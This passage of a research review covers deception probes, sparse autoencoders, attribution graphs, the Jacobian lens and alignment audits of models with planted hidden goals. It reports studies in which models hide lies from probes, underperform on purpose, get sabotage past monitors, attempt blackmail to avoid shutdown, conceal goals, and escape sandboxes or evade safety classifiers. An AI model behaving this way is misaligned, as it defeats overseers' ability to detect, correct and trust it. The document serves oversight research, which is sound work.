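| Following instructions to deceive the user about itself, such as claiming to be human | 0.76 and 0.84 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
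| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.40 and 0.56 | 1.00 and 1.00 |
| Choosing a wrong answer when the right one could help someone do harm | 0.64 and 0.31 | 0.75 and 0.82 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.14 and 0.13 | 0.94 and 0.95 |

The activations evidently contained information about most of these lies, but probes trained on other data didn't detect it. An AUROC of 0.13 means that the probe usually scored honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Reversing its scores would raise the AUROC to 0.87 but ruin its performance on the first kind of lie, so a developer would have to know in advance which kind to expect.

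Probes can fail when they learn to detect something that merely accompanies honesty in their training data. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, examined eight earlier probes using tests that separate truth from things that usually go with it. In one test, a user asks for the answer to 7 + 6 in square brackets. The correct answer appears in round brackets and a wrong answer appears in square ones. A probe that has learned to detect whether instructions were followed will rate the wrong answer as more honest.

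Each of the eight probes failed at least one of three such tests. But a simple linear probe passed all three after being trained on basic facts together with answers that conflict with an instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) likewise found that adding varied writing styles to the training data raised the average AUROC on unfamiliar styles to about 0.98. So narrow training data seems to explain much of the failure.

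### The shortage of verified examples

Better training data for deception is hard to get. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack the examples needed to test a detector of strategic deception, meaning systematically trying to cause a false belief to achieve something. An expert can usually label a request about a toxin by reading it, but to label an answer as strategic deception, she would need to know what the model believed and was trying to do.

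A model that lies because researchers told it to may be playing a role rather than trying to deceive anyone. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret service agent who has a reason to hide a security incident from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would probably write prompts like those in the test, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

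A prompt can also change what a model appears to believe. The researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Its claim to be Qwen contradicts what it says in other conversations, but if the prompt changed its belief, the claim isn't a lie.

When a model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive, researchers can label the answer deceptive with some confidence. But if they use that label only when the plan is written down, they will label all unstated deception as honest. A probe could then get a perfect score by detecting written plans, and researchers wouldn't know whether it could detect unstated deception.

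Luikham's scenarios are closer to the cases that matter because they gave the model an incentive to deceive without instructing it to. Probes trained on this uninstructed deception classified instructed deception with 98 per cent accuracy, but probes trained on instructed deception reached at most 89 per cent on the uninstructed kind. When they also had to distinguish invented claims from omissions, they recognised only 16 per cent of the inventions. The labels for uninstructed deception still came from a language model, whose ratings agreed with a person's 82 to 85 per cent of the time in a check of 120 answers.

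### What more training data can achieve

*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, provides the best recent evidence for deception probes. It avoids the question of motive by training probes to detect any statement the model believes to be false. It assembles 163,016 conversations in which the text shows whether the final statement is false, for example because it contradicts a search result. It then tests the probes on lies that nobody could identify from the text.

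In one such test, two models both denied having a hidden goal, but only one had been trained to have it, so only that one was lying. The probe distinguished the two sets of denials with an AUROC of 0.995. Across eight models with hidden goals, the AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.997. A much simpler method did about as well on average. Researchers asked the model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie.

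One of the eight models had learned to steer business customers towards a fictional cloud company, and to deny this when asked. The probe caught 94 per cent of the denials at a 2 per cent false positive rate. With customers on a free plan, the model behaved normally, and the probe caught only 2 per cent of the same denials. The researchers suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is serving free-plan customers. If so, a developer could test a model in one role and learn little about how it behaves in another.

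The study also tested the probes on lies that no researcher had trained or instructed the models to tell. Models developed in China sometimes make false statements about politically sensitive subjects, and the probes detected these with AUROCs of at least 0.98 in all but the smallest model. But the test excluded ambiguous answers, using only those that a judge model had rated as almost certainly false or almost certainly truthful.

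The probes also did well at monitoring agents that were secretly working on a second task. On one large model, at a 1 per cent false positive rate, the best probe caught 25 to 28 percentage points more suspicious steps than a language model that read the agent's actions. The researchers instructed the agents to pursue the secret task and set the thresholds using the test data, so the probes could do worse in real use. They also expect false positives to be a problem in practice.

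### Why training against a probe weakens it

A probe can stop firing because the model's activations have changed, even though the behaviour it was meant to detect continues. This is more likely if the developer uses the probe's score in training.

Suppose a model tells 100 lies and a probe catches 90 of them. If the developer trains the model until the probe finds nothing, the model may have become honest, or it may have stopped telling the 90 detectable lies and kept telling the other 10. The probe detects no lies in either case, so it is no longer an independent check. A second probe kept out of training would help only if it makes different mistakes from the first.

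*The Obfuscation Atlas* describes training models on programming tasks where they could cheat by writing code that passed the tests without solving the task. When the training included a deception probe, some models stayed honest and others learned to hide their deception from the probe, in some cases by changing their activations.

Developers can also use a probe less directly, to choose which answers a more careful reviewer should check. Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, with an ordinary reviewer who tended to prefer undetected lies to the truth. They set the detector to catch 99 per cent of lies before training. After training, the rate of undetected deception was 34 per cent for the smallest model and 14 per cent for the largest, because training had favoured the lies that the detector missed.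 The detector's false positive rate could also rise to impractical levels when it had learned from a different kind of data.

### Reading the model's reasoning instead

Another way to detect deception is to have a second model read the first one's written reasoning. This takes more compute than a probe, but it can reveal a plan that nobody thought to train a probe for, and a person can check the evidence. It depends on the model writing down what matters. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning and better at controlling what it wrote there. When told to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected and sometimes got sabotage past the company's internal monitors. OpenAI stresses that these findings come largely from tests that gave the model this instruction,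 and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes the system card as saying that the company's standard tests also show a decline in how well the model can be monitored. Probes don't need written reasoning, so they become more attractive if this trend continues. It isn't yet clear that they can replace monitors that read the reasoning, because the monitors that FAR.AI's probes outperformed could see only the agents' actions.

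## Methods that explain a model's internal computation

A probe shows whether a model's activations resemble a pattern someone chose to look for, but not how the model reached its answer. Other methods try to explain that, and their outputs range from a shaded picture to a diagram of intermediate steps. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it describes what the model computed. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful, and researchers have to test explanations indirectly because they have no known correct account of a large model's computation to compare them with.

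### Saliency maps

A saliency map shades the parts of a picture that mattered most to a classifier's decision. The simplest kind uses the gradient. If S is the classifier's score for "bird" and x is the list of pixel values, the map is

E(x) = ∂S/∂x

which gives, for each pixel, how fast the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. For a toy classifier with two pixels and the score S = 3x₁ − x₂, the map is (3, −1). The first pixel has three times as much influence as the second, in the opposite direction.

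People often judged these maps by eye, and a map that highlighted the bird looked right. To test the maps, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and drew a new map at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing about birds, so a faithful map should change. Plain gradient maps and maps from GradCAM, which uses the gradient at a late layer of the network, did change. Maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

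In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels. The network memorised them and did no better than chance on new pictures, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of each handwritten digit. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without a trained model. Some other methods multiply the gradient by the picture, so the bird's outline remained visible even after the network could no longer recognise birds.

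Later work complicated these results. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified produced different maps when the model's weights were randomized. But it also suggested that random weights make gradients noisier, which alone could change a map. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the test pictures. Guided Backpropagation passed when each picture contained two objects and only one determined the label. Its earlier failure may therefore be partly due to test pictures with a single obvious object, which almost any map would highlight.

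Researchers still use the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new image classifier, finds that the maps change greatly when the weights change, and takes this as a sign that the maps show what the model uses in an image. The test doesn't support that conclusion, because a map that changes with the weights must depend on them but could still misrepresent their effect.

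### Sparse autoencoders

A saliency map can highlight a region of a picture or a word in a prompt, but it doesn't show which concepts a model uses between input and output. Looking at single neurons doesn't help much, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation, called superposition, is that the model stores more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, which is a particular pattern across many activations. Only a few concepts are active at any moment, so they seldom interfere with each other.

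A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those directions. Its encoder turns a list of activations x into a much longer list of feature strengths z, most of them zero. Its decoder then tries to rebuild x from the features:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. In the standard version, training adjusts all the weights to make this loss small on average:

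loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second penalises activating many features or activating them strongly. The developer chooses λ to set the balance between the two terms.

Suppose the nurse's question about poisoning produces two activations, x = (3, 1). The dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0) for "poison", (0, 1) for "treatment" and (0.6, 0.8) for "hospital". The encoder multiplies x by each direction to get 3, 1 and 2.6, then subtracts 1 from each to get strengths of 2, 0 and 1.6. The table compares this result with two other ways to split x, with λ = 0.1 and no decoder offset.

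| Poison | Treatment | Hospital | Rebuilt activation | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1.6 | (2.96, 1.28) | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | (3, 1) | 0 | 0.40 |
| 2.25 | 0 | 1.25 | (3, 1) | 0 | 0.35 |

The last two rows both reconstruct the activation perfectly, but the last has a lower loss because its strengths have a smaller sum. If the model had actually combined "poison" with "treatment", the autoencoder would output "poison" and "hospital", and the mistake would not show up in the reconstruction error, which would still be zero.

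In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) measured how many known features sparse autoencoders recover, using artificial activations built from 3,200 features, about 20 of them active at a time. In their more realistic setting, where some features are much rarer than others, all four types of autoencoder tested accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the activations. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features, and the best recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were the most frequent ones. That is a serious problem for safety work, because a feature that represents making a toxin would presumably be rare in ordinary text.

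One concept may also split into several features, so an investigator who follows only one of them underestimates how widely the model uses the concept. In feature absorption, a general feature does not fire where a more specific one does. A "poison" feature might fire on most poisons but not on arsenic, because arsenic has its own feature. Someone who used the "poison" feature to search a million conversations would miss those about arsenic unless she already knew about the gap.

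### Labels for features

The autoencoder produces numbered features, which someone still has to name. Korznikov and colleagues used a common automatic method, in which a language model reads up to 15 of the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description. A second model then uses the description to predict which of 100 new passages activate the feature. Half of them do, so guessing would score 50 per cent.

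A good score can be misleading for two reasons. First, the description is based on the examples that activate the feature most strongly, and Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind noted in March 2025 that weak activations often don't seem interpretable. Second, they pointed out that an average over randomly chosen features gives the same weight to features that fire constantly and features that rarely fire. If the constantly firing features are the hardest to interpret, most of the activity in a typical sentence may lack a good label even though most features have one.

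Testing a label on equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the feature also overstates how well the label predicts activation in ordinary text. Suppose a label is right 90 per cent of the time on both kinds of passage, and its feature fires on one in 1,000 passages of ordinary text. Fewer than 1 per cent of the ordinary passages that fit the label would activate the feature.

### Comparisons with probes and random features

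Smith and colleagues wanted to know whether sparse autoencoders could do something useful that simpler tools couldn't. They tried to detect harmful intent in prompts to Gemma 2 9B, and tested on harmful requests with unfamiliar jailbreaks and on harmless requests that looked harmful. They expected a classifier that used a few meaningful features to handle unfamiliar data better than a linear probe that used every activation, because the classifier would be less likely to learn accidental patterns.

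The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar data. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even its training examples. One that used about 20 could, but it did clearly worse than the probe on the new data. Training the autoencoder further on chat conversations closed only about half of that gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations also did worse, which suggests that the reconstructions had lost some information about harm. The team decided to give research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

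This is strong evidence against using these autoencoders to detect harmful intent. It is weaker evidence that they describe the model incorrectly, because the model may have no single concept of harmful intent. In that case, a description that lists dozens of concepts separately would be correct, even though a probe can combine them into one useful score.

Korznikov and colleagues asked whether the usual quality measures could tell a trained autoencoder from a partly random one. In one version, they let each feature's direction move only a limited distance from its random starting point. This autoencoder explained 79 per cent of the variation in real activations, compared with 85 per cent for a normally trained one. Its labels scored 0.88 against 0.90, and it did as well on a test of editing facts. But the limit still left a lot of room for learning, because it allowed directions to turn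 by up to 37 degrees. In the 2,304-dimensional space they used, two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart.

In a stricter version with directions fixed at random, the explained variation fell to 58 per cent and the score for editing facts dropped from about 0.73 to around 0.6, so training does achieve something. But when the researchers picked the single best feature for recognising a concept, such as a profession or a programming language, the random and trained versions both scored 0.70. A dictionary of 73,728 features will contain some that correlate by chance with almost any concept. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate sparse autoencoders, not a verdict on the method.

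### The case for discovery

Researchers who defend these methods mostly say that they are useful for discovery, which is different from detection. Unlike a probe, an autoencoder lists features that researchers did not specify in advance. In the Google DeepMind project, the team used one to find that harmful and harmless training prompts differed in accidental ways, such as whether they ended in brackets. The team then corrected the data, which also improved the test for the linear probes. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, argue that as models become more complex, the hardest step will often be thinking of the right hypothesis, which simpler tools can then test.

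*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) weakens this argument. It reports that autoencoders also revealed accidental patterns and poor-quality data, but that simple alternatives gave similar results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* adds that future versions may be useful even if current ones aren't. Using autoencoders for discovery still seems reasonable as long as someone checks each discovery by other means, since a false lead then wastes only time. But it gives no assurance about features the autoencoder never found.

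### Changing a component to test an explanation

As with probes, researchers have to change a feature to find out whether the model uses it. Korznikov and colleagues used a fact-editing test that replaces the feature values for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there. The score is higher when the intended answer changes and the others stay the same, because a clumsy intervention could alter the intended answer just by damaging the model.

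A successful intervention shows that changing those activations can affect the output. It doesn't show that the feature's label is complete, or that the model itself divides its computation that way. The version with random directions scored around 0.6 on this test, so features can score fairly well even when their directions were not learned in training.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features influence each other as a model turns one prompt into one answer. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They first trained a replacement for part of the model, with 30 million features that imitate what its neurons do. Then, for each prompt, they calculated how strongly each active feature influenced later features and the answer, removed the minor influences, and grouped related features by hand.

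The replacement is imperfect, so the researchers add "error nodes" that make its totals match the real model's, but nobody can interpret these nodes. The graph also copies the real model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words, without explaining how they arise.

For one prompt, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to favour "Austin". It also showed a shortcut from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features in the real model, it named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered "Sacramento", which a model that relied only on the shortcut would not have done.

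In another case, the model wrote out a calculation that appeared to derive its answer step by step. The graph showed that the model had worked backward from a target answer and made up an intermediate value to fit it. A method that can sometimes catch this is useful to anyone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They say the published cases are the successes, and that even these capture only a small part of what the model does. Their estimate is an informal judgement about prompts they chose, so it doesn't predict a success rate for other prompts. Some of their tests are also weaker evidence than they seem, because the way the researchers hold features in place guarantees that certain internal effects will match the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes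 in the model's output.

### The global workspace paper

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic in July 2026, describes the Jacobian lens, a method that needs no trained dictionary. The lens lists the words that an activation in the middle of the model makes the model more likely to produce, either next or later in the text.

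A small change to the activations h at layer ℓ and position t affects the final layer at that position and every later one. The researchers average this effect over positions and 1,000 prompts:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final layer, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), for t′ ≥ t

The lens multiplies an activation by J(ℓ) and then applies the model's usual last step, which converts final activations into a score for every token. The averaging in J(ℓ) is meant to separate words the model could use in many contexts from words that happen to follow in one. Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer.

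When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. They repeated this on 50 prompts with an unstated middle step, using randomly chosen replacements. The answer that matched the replacement became the model's first choice in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

To check whether the "ant" pattern simply contained some of the pattern for "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the middle step took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answers, before the answer had formed. They also built patterns for the middle steps without using the lens, and split each into the part that the lens can read and the rest. The readable part accounted for only 10 to 15 per cent of the pattern's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61 per cent of trials.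 Swapping the rest changed the answer in 28 per cent of trials, and in only 6 per cent when the researchers kept the effect from passing back through the readable part.

They compare this readable part to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists believe makes information available across the brain. They take no position on whether the model has experiences. *J-Space*, an outside walk-through, reproduces a small example on an openly released model, but most of the original experiments used Anthropic's own models.

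The method also showed that Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in one safety test partly because it recognised the test. In the test's fictional scenario, the model has access to a company's email and could blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional" while the model read the emails. When the researchers suppressed the patterns for these and similar words, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71 to 3 per cent, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often on ethical grounds.

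### What the lens leaves out

The patterns that the lens reads account for at most 10 per cent of the variation in the model's activations. The rest includes computation that affects the output. When the researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage and swapped the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", the model identified the language as French but continued the passage in fluent Spanish. In another test, the model broke lines of text at about the right length, but the lens showed no sign of a character count unless a question required one.

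Gurnee and colleagues call such tasks automatic, and warn that a harmful behaviour might become automatic too if training reinforced it enough. They can't yet predict which tasks will need the readable part. The lens has one pattern per token, so it may miss a concept that has no single-token name. It also lists words without showing how they relate, so "executive", "threat" and "assistant" could appear together whether the assistant is threatening the executive or the other way round. The researchers can't make sense of some lists, and in roughly the first third of the layers the lens shows almost nothing meaningful. They recommend using the lens to flag transcripts for review, but don't claim that monitoring it would be sufficient.

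### From tested prompts to other behaviour

The California experiment supports the claim that, on that prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku used an internal representation of the state to choose the capital. To claim that it usually answers such questions this way, researchers would need to test a sample of similar prompts, as Gurnee and colleagues did with their 50. Even then, if a swap works in 70 per cent of trials, the model may have used another route in the other 30 per cent, or the lens may have misidentified the pattern. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin shows that two routes can operate at once, so finding one doesn't rule out others.

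It is harder still to show that a model has no dangerous mechanism. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has one, and her method would find it a quarter of the time. If she searches and finds nothing, the chance falls only to 7.7 per cent:

(0.10 × 0.75) / (0.10 × 0.75 + 0.90) = 0.077

With a method that would find it 95 per cent of the time, the chance would fall to about 0.6 per cent. Nobody knows the real detection rate for dangerous mechanisms in general, but Lindsey and colleagues think their method would very probably miss the important computation. They say a failure to find problems should change a safety case only very modestly. Finding a problem can count for much more, because the developer can test the suspected mechanism by changing it and watching what the model does.

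## Searching a model for hidden goals before release

An alignment audit is a search for goals or habits that a model's developers did not intend. Auditors question the model, watch how it behaves in staged situations and, if they have access, examine its activations. If they find nothing, how much that should reassure us depends on how likely they were to find a problem if one existed. Nobody can measure that likelihood on an ordinary model, because nobody knows what problems it has. Researchers therefore plant a goal in a model and ask others to look for it.

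In a 2025 Anthropic experiment of this kind, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a reward-hacking objective, so it aimed for whatever scored well in training, even when its developers didn't want that. They also trained it to conceal the objective. Four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model, and three found it. So auditors can find a concealed goal, but four attempts on one model are too few to estimate reliably how often they would. Three successes in four are consistent with a true success rate from about 19 to 99 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The same teams also can't repeat the search once they know the objective.

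### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with a language model, which let them run more than 11,000 searches. They trained versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 behaviours. One version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy.

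The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways. Some models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. Others learned from 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the model had shown it. Many of the models admitted the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to. In the milder version of this training, the models imitated answers that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger version also penalised them for admitting it. Combining each behaviour with both ways of planting it and both versions of this training produced 56 models.

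The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most searches it had one extra tool, which either worked only with text (black-box) or read or changed the model's activations (white-box). At the end of each search the auditor made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the search counted as a success if another language model judged that at least one guess matched.

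| Tool added to ordinary chat | Type | Searches that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | Black-box | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Writing the opening words of the model's answer, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
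| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

The effect of white-box tools depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| How the model learned the behaviour | Training against confession | Change in success with a white-box tool (average of five) |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Milder | +6.7 points |
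| Demonstrations | Milder | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Demonstrations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

The attempt to make models more honest lowers these averages. The other four white-box tools average roughly 3 points better than chat alone across the whole benchmark, a small gain compared with the 16 to 22 points from the best black-box tools.

Interpretability made a large difference in some cases. Using chat alone, the auditor found one model's hidden scepticism about AI regulation in only 1 of 16 searches. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, it succeeded in 8 of 16. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, raised this to 14, but two of the black-box tools reached 15. No white-box tool helped with the model that flattered Anthropic's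 researchers. On one version of that model, the auditor found the behaviour in 15 of 16 searches when it made the model write messages from imaginary users, because many of these users claimed to work at Anthropic.

### Evidence that the auditor did not use

Some of the white-box tools produced good evidence that the auditor failed to use. One planted behaviour was to fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers to the tests. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the auditor kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. Steering models towards honesty, by contrast, often made them report faults they did not have, and the auditor followed these false leads.

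A stronger auditor might therefore get more from the same tools, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap to narrow as auditing models improve. Their results are good evidence about how much these tools help a small model working alone, but weaker evidence about how much an expert could learn from the activations. The auditor also underused black-box tools. It never used the plain text-continuation tool in two-thirds of the searches that offered it, yet that tool became the best in the benchmark once a helper model ran it.

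The auditor also found different behaviours with different tools. With Petri's transcripts, it identified models that agree with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 searches, compared with 17 by chat alone. It identified models that withhold information to protect animals in only 37 searches with the transcripts, compared with 60 by chat alone. A developer who uses both methods would catch more than the averages suggest.

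Every model in the benchmark had a planted behaviour, so the success rates don't measure how often the auditor would flag a normal model. With ten guesses per search, it would presumably report many plausible problems in such a model, and a person would have to check them.

### How planted goals differ from accidental ones

Planted goals may be easier to find than goals that arise in ordinary training. The researchers trained each behaviour into the model separately, in a short extra round. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that such narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's activations. They identified the subject of the training much better by comparing activations before and after it than by prompting the model. A goal that develops over months of training on millions of tasks may not leave such a compact trace.

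The best tool in the benchmark also had an advantage it might not have elsewhere. It asks the model for raw text, and a model that learned a behaviour from 40,000 documents describing it can produce something like those documents. On models trained this way, with the milder training against confession, the tool succeeded in 86.6 per cent of searches. If nobody had described a goal in writing, there would be no such documents to retrieve. On models that had learned from demonstrations and had the stronger training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average success rate across tools was 22.2 per cent.

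Accidental goals could also be easier to find, because a model with a harmless-looking quirk may never have been trained to hide it. However, companies put far more work into making a commercial model sound friendly than researchers put into a test model, so questioning a commercial model might reveal less, and examining its activations might be relatively more useful. The benchmark gives this idea only limited support, because stronger training against confession made questioning less effective but white-box tools did not make up the difference.

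### Interpretability in Anthropic's release decisions

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing the tests it ran before release. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, Anthropic says it "experimented with" using activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features to investigate particular behaviours. It concluded that the model's overall rate of misaligned behaviour was about as low as its predecessor's. This conclusion concerns behaviour, as does most of the evidence Anthropic describes for it, such as automated audits covering thousands of transcripts and reports from people who had tried the model.

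By September, when it released Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic was using interpretability more routinely. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript from the company's automated behavioural audit. A judge then scores the evidence for particular internal states from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the state to something the model chose to do. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic put its analyses of the model's internals in a section on the reliability of the whole alignment assessment, where they serve mainly to check whether the behavioural results can be trusted.

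Anthropic's risk ratings suggest that interpretability had a modest role in its assessments. In June, the company reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that its activations indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. The company still rated the alignment risk from Fable 5, the same model with more safeguards, as "very low". In September, it raised the rating to "low" for the next version because incidents during cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The interpretability finding had not changed the rating, which is defensible because an action taken to please a user is different from one that serves a hidden goal.

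Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Opus 5.5. At launch, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) highlighted the model's scores on the automated behavioural audit, which were the best so far. Anthropic had added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios based on real incidents to its alignment testing, but acknowledged that the testing "still has limits".

The announcement also named outside evaluators, including METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR (2026) examined whether Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research, and stated that it did not attempt to assess the model's alignment in its summary. Outside testing therefore does not necessarily provide evidence about a model's hidden goals.

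Developers also look for hidden goals by monitoring a model while their own staff use it. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic found attempts to get round safety classifiers or network restrictions, along with rarer attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than one in 10,000 monitored responses. All were aimed at finishing the user's task. Anthropic found no deliberate underperformance or evasion of oversight, but the strength of that evidence depends on how well the monitors can detect either. In February, Anthropic had reported that Opus 4.6 was better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks undetected by automated monitors.

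### Models that recognise a test

An audit is less informative if the model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A model may write that it might be in a test, or the only sign may be in its activations.

Anthropic tests the effect by suppressing the activation patterns that represent being tested, then rerunning the test. In the previous section's experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.5, this led the model to attempt blackmail in some runs. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated its automated behavioural audit and tests of deception, flattery and biology knowledge with these patterns suppressed. According to results quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misaligned behaviour and had limited effects elsewhere.

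If a model behaves worse after suppression, it may be treating the situation as real, in which case the altered test predicts its behaviour in use better than the original. The change to its activations may instead have disrupted its judgement in general. Researchers could help to separate these explanations by making random changes of the same size and checking whether behaviour worsens as much. Suppression may also be incomplete, so a small effect doesn't prove that awareness makes little difference.

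Models seem to be growing more aware that they are being tested. In November 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, two versions of one model, which voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's view that this makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict. The company says it also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research.

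Anthropic also gave its models more than 1,800 tasks in a deliberately weakened sandbox, most of which they could solve only by escaping. The table compares the results with the share of behavioural-audit transcripts that scored 6 or more for evaluation awareness.

| Model | Transcripts in which awareness shaped a choice | Sandbox tasks in which the model used files or credentials from outside |
|---|---|---|
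| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Better recognition of tests is unlikely to explain the whole drop in escapes from Mythos 5.1 to Mythos 5.2. Mythos 5.2 had the higher awareness score of the two, but Opus 5.5 escaped about as rarely as Mythos 5.2 with almost the same awareness score as Mythos 5.1. This comparison isn't conclusive, because the awareness scores come from the behavioural audit and not from the sandbox tasks.

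cheema complains that Anthropic reports how common evaluation awareness is in Mythos 5.2 but gives little or no estimate of how it changes the model's behaviour. The criticism seems fair. A score of 6 or more means that awareness influenced a choice, but not whether the choice became safer or more harmful, or by how much. Anthropic had measured the effect of suppression on Opus 4.6 nine months earlier, so it has a method for finding out. The aim, as cheema puts it, is evaluation invariance, meaning that the model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. An invariant model could recognise every test without making the results misleading.

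### Amodei and Nanda on reliable detection

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that interpretability should be able to reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The main argument for relying on interpretability is that a deceptive model can produce the answers its testers want, but faking its internal processing would be much harder.

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in May 2025 that no current approach was likely to give high reliability for systems far more capable than people. By high reliability he meant something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. He had once believed that interpretability could provide this. He accepted that questioning a model has serious weaknesses but thought interpretability had equally serious ones, because its best tools make errors and it misses some concepts. He still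 wanted interpretability as one safeguard among several, because its mistakes may differ from those of other methods.

Amodei's and Nanda's positions are closer than they sound, since a method could detect most problems and still fall far short of 99.9 per cent. On the evidence published by late 2026, Nanda's position looks stronger. In the best available comparison, the most successful tools did not use the model's internals, and the white-box tools helped least where questioning was hardest. Anthropic itself uses interpretability alongside other evidence, much as Nanda recommended. But Amodei's deadline has not passed, and his prediction could still come true if better auditors learn to use what the tools already reveal.

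### What a search that finds nothing can show

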